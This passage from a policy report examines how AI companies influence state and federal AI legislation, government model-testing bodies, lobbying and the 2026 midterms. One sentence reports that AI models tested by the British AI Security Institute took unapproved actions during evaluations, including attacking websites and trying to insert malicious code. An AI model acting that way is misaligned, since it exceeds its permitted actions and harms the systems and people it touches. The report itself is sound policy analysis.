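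Industry groups had opposed the act, and the amendments gave them much of what they wanted. It is harder to tell what caused the changes than in California, where each draft came out of a public committee, because New York's governor and legislative leaders negotiate such amendments in private. Hochul also had her own reason to match California's law, since one standard for both states is easier to defend and follow. And on December 11, shortly before she signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

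Colorado's retreat involved a company more directly. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophes. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Because the Justice Department also sued, it is unclear whether xAI's suit alone would have been enough to change the law.

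### Asking Congress to override the states

In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The 99 votes make the fight look more one-sided than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. AI companies were also divided. Much of the tech industry wanted Congress to override state laws, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a ten-year ban.

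By May 2026, major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a national standard, policy analysts said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue that CCIA expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends largely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption, and a congressional office without an economist would find it hard to check.

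In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way as SB 53, with thresholds of 50 people killed or badly hurt and $1 billion in property damage. Like SB 53, it had companies identify their own risk thresholds.

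The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on July 23. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, and enforce general laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

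Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum, an approach known as floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as part of a series of setbacks for the industry. Floor preemption would let a state keep a numerical risk limit stricter than the federal one, while a full override would replace it with the federal limit.

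Real standards are harder to rank than numbers. If one state requires incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, and the federal law requires audits but allows 15 days for reports, a court or agency has to decide which law protects the public more. Companies that lost the argument in Congress could reopen it there.

At the start of December, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may advance the bill without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build their next models. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that companies wanted one consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on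 AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered the case for a temporary override by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Stopping provisions and adding them

| Bill | Early text | Final or latest text | Who asked for the change | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Reasonable assurance", enforced with a new state division | "Reasonable care", no division; then a veto | Anthropic, by letter, for many of the amendments; OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the US Chamber opposed the bill | Need for votes; objections from members of Congress; Newsom's stated reasons |
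| California SB 53 | No risk standard | Developers set and publish their own thresholds | Anthropic proposed a similar framework in 2024 | Advice from Newsom's experts; commitments companies had already made |
| New York RAISE Act | No deployment at an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Prohibition removed; duties like SB 53's | Industry groups opposed the act | Wish to match California; federal threats to sue |
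| Federal moratorium | No state AI rules for ten years | Removed, 99 to 1 | Much of the industry wanted an override | Republicans' own dislike of regulation |
| FRONTIER Act | States barred from three kinds of new duty | Summary lets stricter state laws stand | Consumer and privacy groups wanted stronger state laws to survive | Democrats' election victory |

Companies did better at removing provisions than at adding them. The legal text or the outcome changed in their favor in four of six state cases: the amendments to SB 1047, its veto, New York's amendments and Colorado's rewrite. They failed to stop SB 53, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it. To override state laws, they needed Congress to add a provision. Two attempts have failed, and the third has turned against them.

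We would expect this pattern from the number of veto points, but groups of six and three cases are too small to measure it. These were also the most prominent bills, and companies may do better on clauses that nobody reports. Two of the four successes came after the legislature had passed a bill, when the governor vetoed it or insisted on changes. A governor is one person whom industry can lobby, and in both states the legislature had been willing to go further.

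Money does not explain the difference between blocking and adding. In the federal lobbying reports required by law, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed spending roughly $3 million in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Those totals cover all federal issues, many of them unrelated to AI in Meta's case. They exclude state lobbying and election spending, such as the campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, when he ran for Congress. Companies spent the most in Washington, where they won the least, though Congress might have passed a strict federal law by now without their lobbying.

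California's 2024 amendments are the only case in which particular changes can be matched to a named company's requests and the sponsor agreed that they were connected. In the other cases, the text moved in the industry's favor, and industry influence may or may not have been one of the reasons. But both bills that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk lost that prohibition before it could take effect, and developers in California and New York now choose their own thresholds.

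## How far do the agencies that test AI depend on AI firms?

Under the California and New York laws, developers choose their own risk thresholds, so somebody outside the companies needs to check whether a model has crossed one. Three government bodies could do this. CAISI, a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, both test frontier models before release. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

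Only the AI Office has legal power over developers. CAISI and the British institute don't set a risk tolerance, so a company that influenced them would change what officials and the public know about a model, but not what the law allows. Such influence would still matter, because a developer could set a sensible risk threshold and exceed it without anyone else finding out.

### Powers, money and access

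| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, test models and, through the Commission, impose fines |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a loan | About £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Small, with some researchers from AI companies | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
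| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary arrangements | A legal right |
| Who can overrule it | The Commerce Secretary and the White House | British ministers | The Commission's leaders and the EU courts |

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it adds half of a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years, to the American total. The British figure in the table comes from Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is ten times what CAISI gets in a year to test every developer's models.

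CAISI also depends on the companies for access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Transformer says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the testers.

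In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly asked for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. The order assigns the Treasury and two security agencies to design the system, and they need only consult the Commerce Department.

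Voluntary access can produce a misleading record even if testers do every test honestly. Suppose a developer finishes ten models, two of which would fail a test for dangerous abilities, and submits seven of the other eight. The testers will report seven passes and no failures, and the public will see no reason to worry about the three untested models.

The British institute did not have full access to new AI models in September 2026, though no one has shown that a company was hiding a bad result. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold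 models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organizations had access to it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But it can't compel a company to hand over a model, and the most important companies whose models it tests answer to another country's government.

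The British institute depends on AI firms for access, but this has not made it obviously timid. In August, according to Reporter.gr, it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code. Transformer notes that the safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The companies write those documents and may have left out some findings.

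### Who decides what is acceptable in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly risks of large-scale harm across the EU. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

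The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on them. The experts also held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

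The experts had a good reason to hold the workshops, since the companies would have to carry out the tests the code described. EPA officials gave a similar reason for talking privately with industry before they proposed a rule. In Europe, though, the successive drafts are public. Researchers could compare them with the companies' written requests, as anyone can with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, but they would still not know what the companies said in the workshops.

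The code lets each developer define acceptable risk, within limits. A company that signs must consider four dangers: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It writes its own criteria for whether a model's risk is acceptable, explains why they are appropriate, and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. The code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe.

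This resembles California's SB 53, except that a European regulator can dispute the company's criteria. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office would still need some idea of acceptable risk to tell a company that its criteria are too loose, and the law gives it no figure. Its staff may end up comparing companies with one another. That could expose one careless developer, but if all of them accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 when 1 in 10,000 would serve the public better, none would stand out.

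### What companies put in writing

American agencies also ask the public for advice on AI, and companies can use written replies to influence the agencies. Tran and colleagues studied 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a general question. All 40 had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report.

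The researchers began with 13,698 comments. They dropped those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source that each comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against 101 comments they had labelled by hand, and compared groups after adjusting for length.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
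|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

(The table's figures for the other groups are the study's estimate for businesses multiplied by its ratios for those groups.) Businesses also relied on weaker sources, citing 83% fewer research articles than websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

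These results are evidence against information capture through comments. If companies were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical material, their comments should contain more of it than a university's, but by this measure they contain less. Tran and colleagues add that the result fits poorly with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

Citations are only a rough measure of how much a regulator has to read. A developer could fill ten pages with its own test results and cite nothing. The researchers also excluded reports that commenters attached to their main submission, where a company might put a lot of material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and most of the extra ones were duplicates or supporting documents. A company can also gain influence by withholding information, in which case we would expect its comments to contain little.

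Companies may divide the work of commenting with their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. The study did not measure whether any comment changed a policy, because many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only public files and leaves out private contact. OpenAI lobbied the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, between July and September 2026, and also contacted the White House, Congress, the State Department and the Small Business Administration. It lobbied on topics including cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and the oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which relays a report by The Verge. OpenAI spent $1.5 million on lobbying that quarter and Anthropic $2.1 million, a record for each. Federal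 filings list the topics and the offices that lobbyists contacted, but a company doesn't have to disclose what it asked for.

### Hiring in both directions

Testing a frontier model requires people who know how to build one, and most of them have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, also worked at OpenAI. Their experience helps them notice when a company's test is too easy, though they may share some of their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks are worth taking.

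AI policy jobs in Washington also went to venture capitalists, including David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's first AI advisers in his second term. Krishnan and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, both came from Andreessen Horowitz, which has argued for lighter rules on AI development.

Officials also leave government for AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, has tracked 98 former senior Biden administration officials who went to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In an article for the group, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls these hires a tool for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

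The count doesn't measure what the companies gained by hiring these officials. The 98 people would fill only about 2.5% of the roughly 4,000 political posts a president appoints, but few of those posts involve AI, and a large share of the officials who understood it may have left for industry. The former officials no longer hold power, so their value to a company would lie in the people they know and the chance that they return to office under a Democratic president, which is why the Revolving Door Project is watching them. The patent examiners, by contrast, were lenient toward future employers while still deciding those employers' cases.

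A company may also hire an official because they already agree. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reports that Buchanan, an architect of a Biden-era rule limiting AI chip exports, was working for Anthropic by May 2025, when he opposed the Trump administration's plan for an AI deal with Gulf states. He favored the same strict approach as before, so his move is weak evidence that a job offer changed his mind.

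Anthropic has hired Republicans too. After arguing publicly with Sacks over whether its warnings about AI were fearmongering, it added an official from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. It also uses lobbying firms with ties to each party.

### Captured by companies, or controlled by a president?

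CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him while he was still settling in. Transformer says that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of CAISSI's parent institute has since been CAISSI's acting director.

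The White House also restricted what the unit could tell the public. In May the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

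In October the White House was planning to put three senior CAISSI officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the unit's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the industry. Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money.

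Carpenter and Moss's test depends on whether companies caused this, and most of the evidence suggests they did not. The Wall Street Journal article reports that OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISSI's power, and in June the company asked for mandatory testing by the unit before release. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI also stood to gain, because mandatory testing would be a barrier to smaller rivals. Sacks, who comes from the industry, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. But the order to stop publishing came from Cairncross, a member of the president's staff who wanted security officials to have more say over models.

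The White House has also acted against individual developers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted them about three weeks later when the company accepted security commitments.

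CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before the export controls took it offline, but Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision. Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders competed to influence the decision. If some of those business leaders got what they wanted, companies may have captured a decision about AI risk without capturing the agency. Outsiders can't tell, because the administration did not publish who asked for what.

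The White House is also divided. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side, who thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A company that loses one adviser's support might still get support from another.

Even so, a president who takes over an agency's decisions removes a veto point. The invented developer with a 0.6 chance at each point gets a change through an agency 36% of the time, but 60% of the time if the White House decides alone. However, its chance of blocking an unwanted rule falls from 51% to 30%, so a company that opposes the president's plans is worse off. The June order lets the government help choose who gets early access to a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in The Register that officials could use such powers as a weapon against companies in conflict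 with the administration.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

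The auditors' question lets the developer decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose a company designs a model to help security teams find flaws in software, and criminals can use it to attack hospitals. The model does what its designers intended, so it could pass the audit, although the public might not accept the risk. An auditor would need a separate standard for how much criminal misuse is tolerable, and the accord as reported doesn't include one.

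The Associated Press notes that AI companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. These evaluators therefore face the same pressure as government testers who rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, and they may also depend on the companies for their fees. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the AP that he didn't see what role government testing would play if companies were also hiring their own evaluators.

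Days after the accord, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the country ahead. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for the technology.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Kupor. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and none of its named leaders is from CAISSI.

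Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the appointments present model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker. But if the government publishes neither the test results nor its reasons for allowing a release, outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted too much risk, let alone whether a company persuaded it to.

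## Does public attention protect legislatures more than agencies?

Many political scientists think business gets its way on technical questions of low "salience," meaning those the public doesn't notice or care much about, but loses when voters care. Voters can remove legislators but not agency officials. If both points are right, developers should find Congress harder to influence as AI becomes more salient, while their influence over an agency would change less.

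### Noisy and quiet issues

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that business has the most political influence when the public is paying little attention. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and politicians deferred to the managers, who knew it best and often sat on the working groups that drafted the rules. The managers generally got what they wanted. They had less control over executive pay, which newspapers covered heavily and voters resented.

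Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) covers several decades of Congress. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business was united. He found that voters and parties fought over these same issues, and that the outcomes depended largely on public opinion and on who had won the last election, even though one might expect companies to be strongest when they are united.

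Neither Culpepper's book nor Smith's compares a legislature with an agency. Some of the low-attention rules that Culpepper studied were statutes, so a legislature that nobody watches is no safer from capture than an agency, as Spence's model also implied. Unlike the business lobby that Smith studied, the AI industry is divided, and some of its money supports stricter rules.

### The money on each side

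That division showed in the midterm elections of November 2026, when two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is an American committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

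Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company has given millions more to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks accept some guardrails and differ most over whether federal law should replace state laws.

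Estimates of the spending differ. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First spent more than $63 million, a figure Public First supplied itself. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts only $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, according to Stan. The networks' totals may be higher because they include state races and other costs. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico, gives $44.4 million for groups that favor regulation and $27.9 million for those allied with the industry. The NDTV Profit and ynet figures both show the pro-regulation side spending more, so the election was not a simple contest between industry money and public opinion.

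NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%), with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight had a 25% chance, we would expect about 41 winners.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows the same effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that AI groups had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

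Spending on a safe seat can still be worthwhile because the primary effectively chooses the member. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought it could do more there to shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But the Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad by one of its committees that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. An election can therefore get a lot of public attention while the donor's own issue gets little.

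Winning candidates may still disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favor AI safety spent more than $19 million to support him, most of it from Public First's network. He lost to Micah Lasher, about 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

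Industry money may not be why a legislator who had crossed the industry lost. Lasher began as the favorite. He had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's total about $18 million, slightly less than the AI safety groups spent.

Transformer also reports that Bores's odds on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mostly from the other candidates. The attack may have helped him by turning a local primary into a national story, though the safety groups' spending could also explain the rise. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

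Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other legislators. Transformer compares the group's strategy to that of Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. The warning would work if it kept a legislator from sponsoring a bill, which election results would not show.

Attention did make the spending harder to continue. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports, and the network's only named Democratic funder distanced himself from it in October. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that in Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who later spoke against a federal override, won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI bill.

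### South Carolina and the national swing

In November, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, by Stan's count. (NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million.) Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

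This looks like the strongest case of voters punishing a politician for siding with AI companies, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. They also won Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $224 million on Republicans. A Republican senator might have lost that year even if nobody had mentioned data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

Both networks supported Republicans, so comparing their results is a rough way to separate the national swing from the politics of AI. If voters were punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. The numbers are small, Public First's Republicans may have had harder races, and voters may not have known which candidates favored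 stricter rules. But the tally fits a swing against the party better than a judgment on AI policy.

Some winners made AI central to their campaigns. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, ran on that record and won a House seat. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, was also elected, though in heavily Democratic San Francisco, where the national swing mattered less.

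### What voters said they cared about

The polls seem to contradict each other. NBC News found that 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in its post-election survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that respondents still put AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

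The questions probably explain most of the difference. A voter can call five things crucial when a pollster asks about each, but can choose only one main reason. The difference matters to a legislator wondering how many supporters she could lose by her vote on an AI bill. In a district with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people. If they all switched from her to her opponent, the margin would move by 6,000 votes, or two points, which would decide only a very close race. If 23% of voters really might switch over the issue, almost no seat would be safe.

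Voters' behavior suggests an answer somewhere in between. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Voters did act on the issue when the ballot separated it from party. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local measures on data centers.

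People can also oppose data centers for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed building data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but this doesn't show that the issue changed their votes.

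According to ynet, campaigners who fear catastrophe turned an abstract worry about human extinction into concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centers. Voters with these concerns may elect legislators who also support safety rules, but a candidate who wins by promising to block a data center has not promised anything about testing AI models.

### Does attention reach the wording of a law?

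Suppose a legislature is considering an AI safety bill that limits the yearly chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000. A member supports an amendment that raises the limit to 1 in 1,000, then votes for the bill. She can tell voters that she voted for AI safety. Her opponent would need a long advertisement, which voters would probably find dull, to explain that she also voted to allow ten times the risk.

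The record on AI bills suggests that this happens. California's legislature moved SB 1047 to the "reasonable care" standard when the bill was already nationally controversial. New York's leaders agreed to drop their ban on releasing dangerous models six months before the Bores primary. Transformer reports that Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. The race made Bores, the law's author, famous, but it did not reopen debate over what the law should prohibit.

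Public attention seems more useful on yes-or-no questions. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws was easy to report, and so is a choice about whether federal law should replace stricter state laws. Public opinion on AI may have helped shift the FRONTIER Act toward allowing stricter state laws, though the Democrats' new majority alone could explain that.

A clause can attract public attention if someone restates it in plain language. Journalists and campaign groups can supply sentences short enough for an advertisement, such as "Companies will grade their own safety tests." But they would have to notice the clause before the vote, and their message would compete with the developer's equally short warning that the rule helps China.

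### Do agencies answer to scandal?

Agency officials aren't elected, but they work for people who are. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the center of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. The state shut down its automatic permitting system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going through, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Public anger changed an agency's policy within months and without a new law, though Abbott still lost his election.

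Officials may also resist companies when few people are watching. In 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative. With little public attention on her work, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety evidence for more than a year, despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors in other countries then linked the drug to severe birth defects. A Senate committee had just weakened a bill on drug testing when American newspapers reported Kelsey's role in July 1962. It took the scandal for Congress to pass a much stronger bill that October.

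The nuclear record is more mixed. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed tighter radiation limits under public pressure, but it hid its emergency cooling tests. Part of the protection that public attention gives an agency also comes through legislators. Yackee found that their attention constrains interest groups.

For frontier AI, that protection depends on outsiders learning what the testers found. Concern about AI grew during 2026, and by Election Day two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. But that same year the White House ordered CAISSI to stop publishing, which kept the testers' findings out of public view.

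## What would make a legislature harder to capture?

Voters rarely hear about the wording of an AI bill, so public attention does little to protect its technical clauses. Reformers have proposed safeguards that could work without public scrutiny. Each would block only some of the ways firms influence legislators, and a determined company could get around most of them.

### Experts who work for Congress

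Lobbyists can offer legislators free help because most offices lack the staff to do the work themselves. The draft AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June ran to nearly 270 pages. At 30 pages an hour, an aide would need about nine hours to read it once. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him with no more instruction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". AI companies sponsor briefings that fill part of this gap in knowledge.

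Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, after the office had produced about 750 reports. In 1993 the office estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released near Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. A legislature would need estimates like this to decide how much risk to accept from AI models that might help someone make a weapon.

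The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) explains how the office earned trust. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, oversaw it. Its staff brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, and its reports set out options without recommending one. A company could still send its engineers, but its critics would hear them and could reply, which they can't do at a private briefing.

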